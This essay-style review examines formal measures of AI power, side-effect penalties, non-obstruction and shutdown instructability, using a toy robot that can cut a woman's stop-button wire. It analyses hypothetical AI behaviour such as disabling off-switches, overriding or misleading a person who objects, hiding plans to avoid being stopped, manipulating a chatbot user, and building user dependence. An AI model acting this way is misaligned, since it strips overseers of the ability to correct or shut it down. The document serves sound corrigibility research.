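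Li and Dennis let one agent turn hostile for one step and compare the result with normal behaviour. *Worst-case ability*, which game theorists call alpha-effectivity, is what an agent can guarantee whatever others do, with no comparison to normal behaviour. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) defines an *alpha power* of a group as a set of possible futures into which some action by the group forces the outcome. This is close to Weber's idea of carrying out one's will despite resistance, but it assumes the resistance is always at full strength.

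For alpha powers, Tarsney's remark about rivalry becomes easy to prove. Suppose you can guarantee a pizza with anchovies and I can guarantee one without them. If each of us can act whatever the other does, we could both take the necessary actions at once, and the pizza would have to both have and lack anchovies. So at most one of us can have such a guarantee. Among the deferential friends, perhaps nobody has one. If one of them holds the phone and places the order, she can guarantee the toppings and the others can guarantee nothing, even though all of them had absolute power by the earlier measure.

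Guarantees alone don't always show whether somebody else has a say. Chen and colleagues describe two robots that control a warehouse gate. The senior robot can open the gate, close it, or delegate the decision to the junior robot. In one scenario, the junior robot then decides. In the other, the gate closes whenever the senior robot delegates. The alpha powers are the same in both scenarios, because the senior robot can force the gate open or closed and the junior robot can force neither. To separate the scenarios, Chen and colleagues use *actual powers*, which are the exact sets of outcomes that an agent's actions leave open. Only in the first scenario does the senior robot have an action that leaves both outcomes open.

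The stop button has the same structure. When the robot heads for C and the button works, either C or S can follow, depending on what the woman does. When C is locked, only S can follow, and when the robot has cut the wire, only C can. The robot can guarantee the same outcomes (A, B or S) with the working button as with the locked door, but its actual powers differ in all three cases.

### The button in the worst case

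It is possible to turn the guarantee into a number that is comparable with POWER. As before, draw the robot's reward R for each end state at random between 0 and 1, but now assume that the woman does whatever is worst for the robot:

worst-case score = E[max over a of min over b of R(a, b)],

where a is the robot's action, b is the woman's, and R(a, b) is the reward of the end state that results. If the robot heads for C while the button works, it gets the lower of its rewards for C and S. It could do at least as well by going straight to S, so C adds nothing to what it can guarantee. That leaves A, B and S, and a score of 3/4. If the woman instead did whatever suited the robot best, all four end states would be available and the score would be 4/5.

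The gap between the two scores, 4/5 − 3/4 = 0.05, measures how much the robot depends on her. C has the highest of the four rewards a quarter of the time. In those cases, a hostile woman forces the robot to take its second choice, which lowers its reward by 1/5 on average, and a quarter of 1/5 is 0.05.

| Version | POWER, given what she actually does | Score if she is most hostile | Score if she is most compliant | Gap |
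|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 4/5 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 0.05 |
| Opposed | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 0.05 |
| Locked door | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Cut wire | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0 |
| Misled | 4/5 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 0.05 |

The worst-case score helps most clearly with the third question, about losing the means to resist. Cutting the content woman's wire doesn't change the robot's ordinary POWER, but it raises the worst-case score from 3/4 to 4/5 and closes the gap. The worst-case score therefore reflects the loss even though nothing different happens that day. The result also depends less on how the modeller counts states. Splitting S into two end states was enough to keep ordinary POWER from reflecting the opposed woman's resistance, but the worst-case score is still lower while the button works (23/30, or about 0.77) than after the robot cuts the wire (4/5).

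The gap is also more useful for the second question, since it is 0.05 for the woman and 0 for the locked door, while the worst-case score is 3/4 for both. But the gaps differ because the modeller has already decided who counts as an agent. An engineer who plans for the worst might model an unreliable lock as jamming at the most damaging moment, and the lock would then have a gap of 0.05 as well. The formula measures how much the robot depends on whatever the modeller has treated as the other player, so it cannot distinguish people from objects.

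The gap also doesn't show whether anyone objects. The content woman and the opposed woman have the same worst-case score and the same gap, so the answer to the first question is no. Ordinary POWER at least changed when the opposed woman pressed the button. A worst-case score already assumes that she will press it whenever that hurts the robot, so what she actually does makes no difference. The gap measures only the means to resist, so it is the same for a woman who likes the boxes, one who hates them but says nothing, and one who is about to press the button.

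A worst-case score can overstate even people's means to resist. It is based on the most hostile possible behaviour, which includes things nobody would do, such as pressing the button at great danger to herself. With many people, it also includes perfectly coordinated resistance. The inhabitants of a city could stop almost any machine if they all acted together, so the score might show considerable means to resist when in practice they have very little.

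Using the worst-case score as a robot's objective is also risky. It gives the robot a reason to cut the wire of a woman who supports it completely, because its score rises from 3/4 to 4/5 when it no longer needs her support. An ordinary reward-seeking robot that correctly predicted her behaviour would gain nothing by cutting the wire.

### Guarantees and advice

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) applies the worst-case idea to the human instead of the AI. The AI in his model can only give advice. The person follows it some fraction ε of the time and otherwise acts on her own judgement. Her power is the value she can guarantee no matter what the AI says, calculated separately for each utility function she might have. Oberman connects this with the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, on which someone's arbitrary power over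 you matters even if they never use it.

The calculation covers every utility function, so cutting the wire affects the result even when the woman is content. Without rooms A and B, the robot can only head for C or switch itself off. Someone with the opposed woman's wishes can then guarantee herself 0.6 if the button works, but 0 if it is dead. Cutting the wire therefore lowers the entry for those wishes, even if the woman in the building currently has different ones.

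Oberman is mainly interested in how ε grows. In his example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can no longer work out the route alone. Her goals have not changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling it. He proves that her guarantees never increase as ε rises, provided the AI could recommend anything she might do herself. If the opposed woman follows the robot's advice a quarter of the time, and the robot always advises her to leave the button alone, she can guarantee only 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.

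An AI that earns reward for approval in each round may have an incentive to increase this reliance if the relationship lasts long enough to make doing so worthwhile. In Oberman's worked example, the AI's best policy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. A fixed cap on influence limits how much of her guarantee the person can lose, and resetting the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive, but neither restores value that the AI has already diverted.

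This covers one way of leading a person not to object, in which she defers without changing her mind. The misled woman has changed her mind, and on the fourth question the robot's scores are the same for her as for the content woman. Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work. His index of disempowerment offers a possible starting point, because it values outcomes by the person's original wishes. By those wishes, boxes in C are worth 0 to the misled woman. She would have had 0.6 if nobody had ever switched the robot on, so she has lost 0.6. The content woman has gained 0.4. However, an index tied to original wishes would record the same loss of 0.6 if the robot had given the opposed woman an honest and convincing reason to want the boxes in C.

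## Side-effect penalties: from the AI's own options to what other people can attain

Oberman's index compares a person's situation with what it would have been if nobody had switched the robot on. Researchers who study side effects put a similar comparison into the robot's objective. Designers who reward a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to mention the vase in its path, and they can't list everything it might break. A *side-effect penalty* makes that list unnecessary by lowering the robot's reward whenever the robot changes, relative to a baseline, what it or people can achieve.

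### Penalising changes in the robot's own options

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) in *Conservative Agency* (2019). They assume that designers will get a robot's reward function wrong, notice the mistake and correct it. The correction comes too late if the robot has already broken the equipment it needs for the right goal. Since nobody knows the right goal in advance, the designers give the robot a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them. This can work because the abilities to pursue different goals overlap. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves vases.

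Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the attainable utility for auxiliary goal i if the robot takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the robot's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

Here scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets how cautious the robot is. The robot never pursues the auxiliary goals.

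The vertical bars mean that AUP penalises gains as well as losses, even gains that nobody minds, such as a robot becoming better at the right goal. A penalty on losses alone would leave the robot free to hide from its designers to avoid being shut down. If the robot predicts that they will shut it down if it does nothing, hiding would raise its attainable utility for almost all goals, because it couldn't pursue any goal after a shutdown.

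*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a measure called *relative reachability*. It measures how easily the robot could reach each possible state, without using auxiliary goals, and averages the losses compared with the baseline, ignoring gains.

The baseline that a penalty compares outcomes with matters as much as the measure it uses. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry diner. When the baseline was the starting state, robots using either relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt. Nobody can restore a meal once the diner has eaten it, so the penalty treated an ordinary human act as damage for the robot to prevent. This incentive disappeared when the baseline was what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

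### The off-switch test

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in several small grid worlds. In one, called Correction, the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but the episode ends early unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. It can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best result is for it to accept the shutdown and fail at its task. The penalised robots, except the one using relative reachability, had 30 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67.

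| Variant | How it works | Disabled the off-switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Compares each action with doing nothing at that step | No |
| Inaction AUP | Compares with never having acted at all | No |
| Starting-state AUP | Compares with the starting state | Yes |
| Decrease-only AUP | Penalises losses but not gains | Yes |
| Model-free AUP | Compares the two choices only one step ahead | Yes |
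| Relative reachability | Penalises only lost reachability | Yes |
| Ordinary learner | Has no penalty | Yes |

The model-free variant's failure shows how easily a penalty can miss a shutdown. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step on which the robot is still running. If the robot disables the switch now, its attainable utility is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for the test's γ of 0.996. If it does nothing now, it could still disable the switch on the next step, so its attainable utility is only 1 lower. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas comparing with an actual shutdown would give 250. Full AUP avoids this by simulating several more steps of doing nothing, so it compares a running robot with one that has shut down.

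Krakovna and colleagues ran the same test with other combinations. With inaction as the baseline, they also found that robots disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses and left it alone when the penalty covered gains too. But the pattern disappeared in another grid world, where an interruption left the robot stuck instead of ending the episode. Like POWER, the result therefore depends on how the modeller represents being stopped. The researchers also warn that penalising gains can prevent a robot from making changes that people want.

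The off-switch test contains no person. A timer triggers the shutdown, and the robot would treat a power cut the same way. Turner acknowledged this gap in his AXRP interview.

### What AUP charges for cutting the wire

In the example with the boxes, suppose the auxiliary goals are random rewards for A, B, C and S, as in the calculation of POWER. If the robot's model predicts that the woman will press the button, the robot's average attainable utility is 3/4 with the wire intact and 4/5 after it cuts the wire, so the penalty before scaling is 0.05. (All the figures for the example are again illustrative.) Unlocking a door to room C has the same effect on the robot's options and the same penalty. If the model predicts that she won't press the button, cutting the wire doesn't change what the robot can attain, so the penalty is zero.

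AUP therefore penalizes the robot for overcoming resistance that the robot expects, but not for removing means of resistance that it expects nobody to use. The robot can cut the content woman's wire without penalty, and also the wire of a woman who hates the plan but is too frightened to press the button.

The penalty of 0.05 is small because a robot that does nothing here can still use rooms A and B. If the woman were about to switch the robot off whatever it did, its average would be 1/2 with the wire intact and 4/5 with the wire cut, so the penalty for cutting it would be 0.3. This case is closer to the off-switch test, where doing nothing means being shut down.

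A designer might try to protect the wire by raising λ, but that can also stop the robot from doing its job. Putting boxes in C permanently gives up the other end states, which incurs a penalty of 0.3. Suppose boxes in C are worth 1 to the robot and everything else is worth nothing. After scaling, it will do the job for a content woman if λ is below about 2.7, and it will cut an opposed woman's wire to do the job if λ is below about 2.3. So λ must be between those values for the robot to do the job when she welcomes the boxes and leave her wire alone when she doesn't.

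Later work has made AUP easier to apply but has not added people to it. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects in a more complicated simulation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the attainable utilities with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

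### Scoring what other people can attain

AUP penalises a side effect even if everybody likes it. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) argues that a side effect is bad when it impedes the future wellbeing or agency of others, so the robot should look at what others can attain rather than what it can.

Their robot doesn't know what other people want. It has a set of possible value functions V, each of which gives the total reward someone can expect from a given state onwards, and a probability P(V) for each. The value functions could belong to different people, or they could all be guesses about one person. The robot earns α₁ · r₁ at each step, where r₁ is its ordinary reward. When it finishes its task in a final state s′, it earns

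α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′),

where F scores how good s′ is for others. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". With α₂ at 0 the robot is oblivious to other people, and with α₁ at 0 it ignores its own reward. They define F in three ways:

- the expected value, Σ P(V) · V(s′);
- the worst case, which is the lowest V(s′) among all the value functions with a probability above zero;
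- the expected value without credit for improvements, Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state.

They tested the expected value in a simulated kitchen that somebody else uses after the robot. For comparison, they trained a robot to consider only how well it could itself do the next person's task. This approach is based on a later method by Krakovna and others, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). Each cell below gives the robot's extra steps, followed by the next person's.

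| Scenario | Ordinary reward | Robot's own future tasks | Others' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad scenario, the ordinary robot leaves the fridge open and ruins the food. In the peanut scenario, the next person has an allergy that the robot doesn't have. A robot that imagines itself as the next cook only cleans the kitchen, which takes one step, while a robot that considers the actual person disinfects it, which takes two. In the salt scenario, a tall robot that thinks only of itself leaves the salt on a shelf that a shorter person takes longer to reach. In the cookie scenario, the method leads the robot to help as well as avoid harm, by switching on an oven it doesn't need itself.

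The peanut and salt results are good evidence that a robot's own abilities can be a poor stand-in for other people's. But the experiments were deliberately simple. The robot knew exactly what the next person valued, and none of the kitchen users objected to the robot's goal.

Another experiment comes closer to representing opposition. Three agents want to reach an exit, and each loses 1 point per step. The shortest route crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. A robot that gives her losses no weight walks across the garden. With a weight of 1 it goes around, and with a weight of 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer route. The owner's objection affects the robot only through the points she loses, so a robot that gives those points no weight ignores her objection, however strong it is.

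### The wire and the woman's own values

In these experiments, other people act only after the robot has finished, so nobody can stop it. An earlier version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) also lets agents act at the same time. In that version, the robot earns a weighted share of the others' rewards at every step.

They tested this in a workshop where two agents need the same key. A selfish robot earned −24 and left with the key, and the second agent earned −123. When the robot gave the other agent's reward a weight of more than about 0.011, it took one extra step to return the key, and the second agent's result improved to −33. The threshold is so low because that one step saves the other agent 90 points. With a weight above 1, the robot let the other agent go first. When the selfish robot has the key, the second agent waits. Its fixed policy includes no way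 to block the door or take the key back, so the harmed agent never resists in this experiment.

The simultaneous version fits the woman with the stop button. Suppose the robot heads for C. If the opposed woman's button works, she stops the robot and gets 0.6. If the robot has cut the wire, she gets 0, so she loses 0.6. The content woman gets 1 either way, so she loses nothing. If the robot assigns equal probability to dealing with either woman, the expected loss from cutting the wire is 0.3.

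| What the robot does | AUP penalty, before scaling | Loss in the woman's attainable value |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the opposed woman's wire | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Cuts the content woman's wire | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts the wire without knowing which woman is there | About 0.035 | 0.3 expected |
| Unlocks room C in an empty building | 0.05 | None |

The score changes with the person's wishes, whether or not she acts on them. If the opposed woman is too frightened to press the button, cutting the wire does her no further harm, but storing boxes in C still leaves her 0.6 worse off than if nobody had switched the robot on. Neither POWER nor AUP registers this silent opposition.

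A robot can register a person's opposition and still act against it. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for boxes in C and 0 for being stopped. If it weights its own reward at 1, it will cut the opposed woman's wire unless it weights her reward above 1.67. With the weights used in the kitchen experiments, which were both 1, it would cut the wire.

The score also distinguishes the resisting woman from the locked door, because the modeller gives the woman a value function and the door none, so unlocking the door takes nothing away from anybody. Alamdari and colleagues originally included processes such as climate and waterways among the "others" that a robot should consider. A modeller who gave value functions to non-human things like these could make a stuck door look like an objector.

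The measure counts the loss of her means to resist only so far as the robot thinks she might want to use them. If the robot is certain that she is content, it can cut the wire without penalty. This is a serious gap, because she might change her mind the next day. Two later measures, non-obstruction and goal-attainment power, address it by considering goals she doesn't currently have.

Alamdari and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a version that scores which *options* people still have, where an option is a skill or task that someone can start only in certain states. If "stop the robot" is one of two options and the robot weights them equally, cutting the wire lowers the score by 1/2 even if the woman is content. But they define each weight as the probability that someone will attempt that option. If the robot accurately estimated that the woman would never press, "stop the robot" would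 have zero weight, and cutting the wire would again not lower the score.

They illustrate this version with five people who each need a key to reach a mail room. A robot that gives them little weight leaves the key where only two of them can get it. With a higher weight, it chooses a place that four can reach, and with an even higher weight, it walks to a distant place that all five can reach. At the middle weight, one person can't collect her package because helping her would take the robot too many steps.

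### Where the values come from

All of this requires the robot to know roughly what people value. Alamdari and colleagues suggest watching the environment, running simulations or crowdsourcing, but they don't attempt any of these. They also warn that a wrong distribution could make a robot appear to help people when it doesn't. In the follow-up paper *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023), Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith still call the source of the distribution an important challenge, and propose inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour.

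Behaviour is weak evidence of what people want when their opposition is hard to detect. If a woman is too frightened to press the button, a robot that learns from her behaviour may conclude that she is content. *Be Considerate* would then give her opposition no weight, even though its formula could represent it.

In *empathic Q-learning*, from *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), the robot instead estimates another agent's reward by working out what it would itself receive in that agent's place. This helps the robot avoid actions that would harm almost anyone. But a robot that values boxes in C would assume that the woman does too, so it would miss her opposition.

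Even accurate values leave a problem of scale. If the opposed woman's numbers were twice as large, the penalty for cutting her wire would be 1.2 instead of 0.6, although her preferences would be the same. Alamdari and colleagues recognise this as an old philosophical problem. A designer can correct for it by adjusting the weights, but they say appropriate weights may be hard to find.

### When one person's gain outweighs another's objection

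Suppose the opposed woman has two colleagues who both want the boxes in C. If she stops the robot, each of the three gets 0.6. If the robot cuts the wire, she gets 0 and each colleague gets 1. She loses 0.6 and her colleagues gain 0.8 in total, so a robot that adds up the three people's values has a reason to cut the wire.

This is partly intentional. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) say in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* that a well-aligned agent should contribute to the welfare of the collective but doesn't have to conform to others' preferences. That is reasonable, since a robot that obeyed every objection could do very little in a shared building. But under this rule, whether the woman can stop the robot depends on how many colleagues disagree with her.

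Their other scoring rules give more protection. When improvements earn no credit, the colleagues' gains don't count and her loss of 0.6 remains. But if the robot does her an unrelated favour worth 0.6, her total value returns to its starting level and the penalty vanishes, whether or not she would have accepted the exchange. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy under this rule might cause harm and do just enough good to offset it.

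The worst-case rule also protects her, since cutting the wire lowers the smallest value in the group from 0.6 to 0. But if a fourth person gets 0 whatever the robot does, the smallest value is always 0, and the opposed woman's loss no longer affects the score. The rule can also give too much influence to an unlikely objection, because it includes every value function the robot considers possible.

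Alamdari and colleagues also mention two other possibilities, a generalised Gini rule and voting. The Gini rule would give more weight to people who expect lower returns, so it would count the opposed woman's loss more heavily without ignoring everyone else. Voting could combine the values within a group, although her two colleagues would outvote her under a simple majority.

### Losses that nobody imposed

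F depends only on where people end up, whatever the cause. The opposed woman loses 0.6 whether a storm breaks the wire or the robot cuts it. A robot that can't influence the storm has no reason to change its plans. But one that could repair the wire would gain as much from repairing storm damage as from not cutting the wire, even though many people would consider these different duties.

A better baseline can separate some of these cases. *Be Considerate* compares outcomes with the initial state, so it counts the storm as a loss. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* compares them with what would have happened under a default policy, such as doing nothing, and ignores tasks that would have become impossible anyway. *Be Considerate* leaves such baselines to future work, but its approach doesn't rule them out. With an inaction baseline, the AI would still be penalized for cutting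 the wire but not for the storm.

The baseline would distinguish losses the robot causes from losses it doesn't, but it wouldn't distinguish an accident from an override. The woman would lose the same 0.6 whether the robot rolled over the wire by mistake or cut it to defeat her. This may be acceptable for preventing harm, but as a record of opposition it omits that the robot prevailed against someone who was trying to stop it.

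### Leading someone not to object

AUP penalizes the robot by 0.05 for misleading the opposed woman, because the robot's options grow once she no longer presses the button. The penalty is the same if the robot gives her an honest reason to change her mind. *Be Considerate* gives a loss of 0.6, the same as Oberman's index, if the modeller uses her old wishes, and a gain of 0.4 if the modeller uses her new ones.

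Klassen and colleagues extend the method to people who can't see everything. Their value function depends on both the state and what the person has observed, because her observations determine what she will do. In one of their kitchen experiments, the floor is wet, and a robot taking the shortest route would knock over the warning sign, causing the human to slip and lose 10. A robot that accounts for her limited knowledge goes around the sign, losing 2 itself. In another experiment, such a robot puts dishes and utensils back where she expects to find them. A robot with the ordinary reward puts everything in one cupboard, and a person who checks only the usual place can't complete her task.

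This can separate deception from honest persuasion when the woman's opposition depends on a factual belief. Suppose she objects because she thinks the boxes contain something dangerous. If they are safe and the robot tells her so, she stops objecting and gains 0.4. If they are dangerous and the robot claims they are safe, she stops objecting and loses 0.6. The formula gives the right answer in both cases, provided the robot's distribution reflects what the boxes are actually worth to her. It doesn't help in this way if the robot changes her goals instead of her beliefs, because the modeller still has to decide which goals count.

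Klassen and colleagues also point out that their method cannot directly penalise false beliefs, because a belief matters only through its effect on the person's expected reward. This can reward a robot for concealment. In their last experiment, the human would eat expired food if she saw it in an open cupboard, so the considerate robot closes the door and she never learns the food is there. That seems harmless in a kitchen, but suppose a robot expects the woman to benefit from boxes in C and to press the button if she finds out where it is going. It estimates that she gets 1 if it hides the plan and 0.6 if she stops it, so the expected-value rule gives the robot a higher score for keeping her from finding out.

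## Counterfactual preferences: what would happen if people wanted something else

Penalties on other people's losses don't protect the woman's wire if the robot is certain that she is content. In 2020 Turner proposed a test called *non-obstruction* that covers this case. An AI passes if switching it on would leave people no worse off, whichever goal they had from a chosen set.

### Comparing the AI on with the AI off

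The modeller chooses a set of goals G and a human model π, where π(g) describes how the person would act if her goal were g. The AI's policy stays fixed throughout. The AI is non-obstructive if

V_g(on, π(g)) ≥ V_g(off, π(g)) for every goal g in G,

where V_g is the value the person can expect by the standards of goal g.

Turner illustrates this with a choice of three outcomes. Without the AI, a person can have either doughnuts or dogs. The AI can also produce pancakes, and once it is on, it makes the choice. If it always produces pancakes, it helps people who like pancakes best and obstructs everyone else. If it always produces doughnuts, it obstructs people who prefer dogs. The AI doesn't know the person's goal, so its single policy can't depend directly on that goal. But her behaviour does depend on it, so the AI can avoid obstructing her by leaving her some control over the result.

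The test covers potential opposition even if nobody actually objects. The modeller works out what would happen to a person who did object, and the AI fails if even one result is bad.

Turner used the idea to explain why people want AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that they let people correct them and don't manipulate people. He thinks corrigibility is mostly a means to non-obstruction, and that an AI can have one without the other. An AI that hid somewhere, replaced the small amount of energy it used and never bothered anybody would be impossible to correct, but it would obstruct hardly any goals. Another AI might never resist correction but act so fast that nobody could correct it in time.

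### Two possible goals and one button

Suppose the robot always heads for room C, and G contains the opposed woman's goal and the content woman's goal. (The figures for the example are illustrative, as before.)

| Situation | Value if she is content | Value if she is opposed | Does the robot obstruct either goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot never switched on | 0.6 | 0.6 | Baseline |
| Robot on, button works | 1 | 0.6 | No |
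| Robot on, wire cut | 1 | 0 | Yes, the opposed goal |

With a working button, the woman lets the robot carry on if she is content and stops it if she is opposed, so she gets at least 0.6 either way. After the robot cuts the wire, she would get 0 if she were opposed. The robot therefore fails the test even if she is content and always will be. The test is right to fail a robot that removes her means to resist, and it does so whatever probability the robot assigns to opposition.

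Averaging over the two goals would be less protective. If the robot were 95 per cent sure that the woman was content, the average with the wire cut would be 0.95, well above the baseline of 0.6. Turner's test requires every goal in the set to pass separately, so a gain for one goal can't offset a loss for another.

The overall result is the same whatever the woman actually wants, because the set includes both goals regardless of who is in the building. Someone who knows her goal can look up the value for that goal, but the overall result shows only whether the robot would get in the way of somebody with one of these goals.

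An empty building with a locked door has no human goals to obstruct. If a woman is there but a lock, rather than her button, stops the robot, she gets 0.6 under either goal, because the lock stops the robot whatever she wants. A working button lets the outcome depend on her goal and gives her 1 if she is content. The robot passes the test in both cases, but the individual values still distinguish her control from a mechanical obstacle.

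### Choosing the goals

The result depends heavily on which goals are in G. If the set contains only what people want today, the test no longer protects people who change their minds. If it contains every possible goal, every AI fails, because switching on any AI obstructs the goal of never having an AI switched on. Turner excludes goals he considers silly, such as this one. He also thinks an AI could reasonably obstruct someone who wanted to torture people.

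Less extreme goals cause difficulties too. Suppose another woman values a robot that was never switched on at 0.6 but a stopped robot at only 0.5, because she would have to drag it out of the corridor. If she doesn't want boxes in C either, the robot obstructs her even though her button works. Her goal is reasonable, so the modeller needs a reason to exclude it. The formula doesn't determine whose possible objections matter, so the modeller has to decide that when choosing the set of goals.

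Requiring every goal to pass also rules out some good trade-offs. Suppose people are unsure which of two goals they have, and their current plan works well for the first but poorly for the second. An AI could tell them about a plan that is 99 per cent as good for the first goal and far better for the second. The strict test would forbid this, because the new plan is 1 per cent worse for the first goal.

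Turner answers this kind of objection by allowing a small margin, for example by requiring the AI to preserve at least 98 per cent of the value for each goal. A stop button that fails once in fifty presses gives the opposed woman a value of 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.588, so the robot fails the strict test but just passes with the margin. This seems sensible for small losses, but someone still has to decide how much loss a person should have to accept.

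### What would have happened without the AI

The baseline is what people would achieve with this AI switched off, but they might then switch on a different one. Suppose whenever the building manager leaves the first robot off, he starts a second robot that also heads for C and has already disabled the button. The opposed woman's baseline is then 0 instead of 0.6. The first robot can cut the wire and still pass the test, because she would have had boxes in C anyway. The second robot passes for the same reason. Abizadeh's example of three assassins has the same problem, since testing whether each one made a difference clears them all.

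The baseline can become even harder to determine if the manager starts another similar robot whenever one fails. The value with the robot off then depends on the next robot, whose own baseline depends on the one after that. In the extreme case, an AI that destroys humanity would pass if another AI would soon have done so anyway.

In response, Turner suggests interpreting the baseline with some common sense, by imagining what people could achieve by their own efforts over a limited period, such as a month, without similar AI systems. In the example, this restores the baseline of 0.6, and the robot fails the test again. However, the test no longer compares what would really happen in the two cases. It measures the AI against a standard of how much control people ought to keep, and the modeller has to defend that standard.

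### How well people pursue their goals

The result depends as much on the model of human behaviour as on the goals. If the opposed woman is too frightened to press a working button, she gets 0 with the robot on and 0.6 with it off, so the robot obstructs her. A modeller who assumes that she always makes the best choice would instead predict that she presses the button and gets 0.6 even with the robot on, and would therefore miss her silent opposition.

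Assuming too much competence also creates a loophole. The AI could arrange things so that people do very well if they act perfectly and disastrously if they make a mistake. For example, the robot could lock the button in a safe and leave her a puzzle whose solution is the combination. A perfect reasoner would solve it in time, so the robot would pass even if no real person could solve it.

If the model is realistic, the baseline includes people's mistakes. This avoids the loophole, but an AI might then count as non-obstructive partly because people would have done badly without it. A realistic model also has to predict how people would behave with goals they have never had, which nobody can do reliably.

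Turner accepts that the comparison is extremely hard to calculate. He says he offers non-obstruction as a way of understanding alignment, not as a criterion for selecting an AI's policy. He compares it to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move but aren't a plan for reaching the moon. This answers the complaint that the test would be a poor training objective. The objections about goals, baselines and competence still matter even if the test is only descriptive, because they change which AI systems count as obstructive.

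### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formalised these ideas for an AI that a person may want to shut down. They use a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on others and lets the modeller calculate what would happen if someone set one variable by hand. The AI first makes a decision that may influence the person. She then decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI makes a second decision that may affect whether it shuts down. Her utility depends on the result. The AI's second decision and the shutdown are separate variables, so the model can represent an AI that tries to shut down but has already created other agents that keep running.

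An AI is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience:* P(the AI shuts down | do(she requests shutdown)) = 1.
- *Vigilance:* the AI's behaviour ensures that she requests shutdown whenever, given the information she has, she should expect shutdown to be better for her than letting the AI continue.
- *Caution:* E[her utility | do(the AI shuts down)] ≥ 0, where 0 is a neutral level.

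The "do" means the modeller sets the variable directly, regardless of what would normally cause it. Obedience therefore covers even requests the person would never make. Carey and Everitt also define a weak version, which covers only requests the person actually makes. A robot that has cut the contented woman's wire passes the weak version because she never presses the button, but it fails the full version because pressing the button would do nothing.

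If we take 0.6 as the neutral level, the three conditions separate several ways of losing control in the example.

| Situation | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button works; either woman uses it when she needs to | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Button works; the opposed woman is too frightened to press | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wire cut; the woman is content | No | Yes | Yes |
| Button works; stopping the robot would now cause an accident | Yes | Yes | No |

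In the last case, the robot has wedged itself under a heavy shelf on its way to C, and stopping it now would bring the shelf down. Suppose stopping it is therefore worth −0.2 to the opposed woman, while boxes in C are worth 0. She reluctantly lets the robot finish. Her button works and she judges correctly, but the robot has made resisting worse for her than giving in.

Carey and Everitt show that shutdown instructability implies appropriate shutdown, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. It avoids harm because the user requests shutdown whenever she should prefer it, and the AI obeys. Otherwise, she expects continuing to be at least as good as shutdown. Her expected utility is therefore at least as high as it would be if the AI always shut down, and caution keeps that baseline at or above the neutral level.

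Carey and Everitt's result about autonomy connects this definition with Turner's. They prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's goals and behaviour that leaves her vigilant. To prove that a disobedient AI would obstruct somebody, they construct a utility function that heavily penalises the situations in which it disobeys. The result therefore requires a very broad set of possible goals. Turner's harmless AI in hiding can still be non-obstructive for a narrower set.

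Carey and Everitt's non-obstruction test compares continuing with shutting the AI down, whereas Turner's compares switching the AI on with leaving it off. In the shelf case, continuing gives the opposed woman 0 and stopping gives her −0.2, so the robot passes their test. It fails Turner's because she would have had 0.6 if nobody had switched it on. Because Carey and Everitt use shutdown as the baseline, they need a separate requirement, caution, to stop an AI from making itself indispensable.

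Carey and Everitt also show that an AI can serve a person's wishes without leaving her in control. In their main example, a person is equally likely to value or dislike talking to a chatbot. One chatbot doesn't influence her and obeys her request. Another manipulates her into requesting the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she requests. The two reversals cancel out, so both chatbots continue exactly when she values the conversation and give her an average utility of 1/2. These results don't reveal that she has no control over the second chatbot, but the difference appears if she comes to care only about being obeyed. The second chatbot then gives her −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

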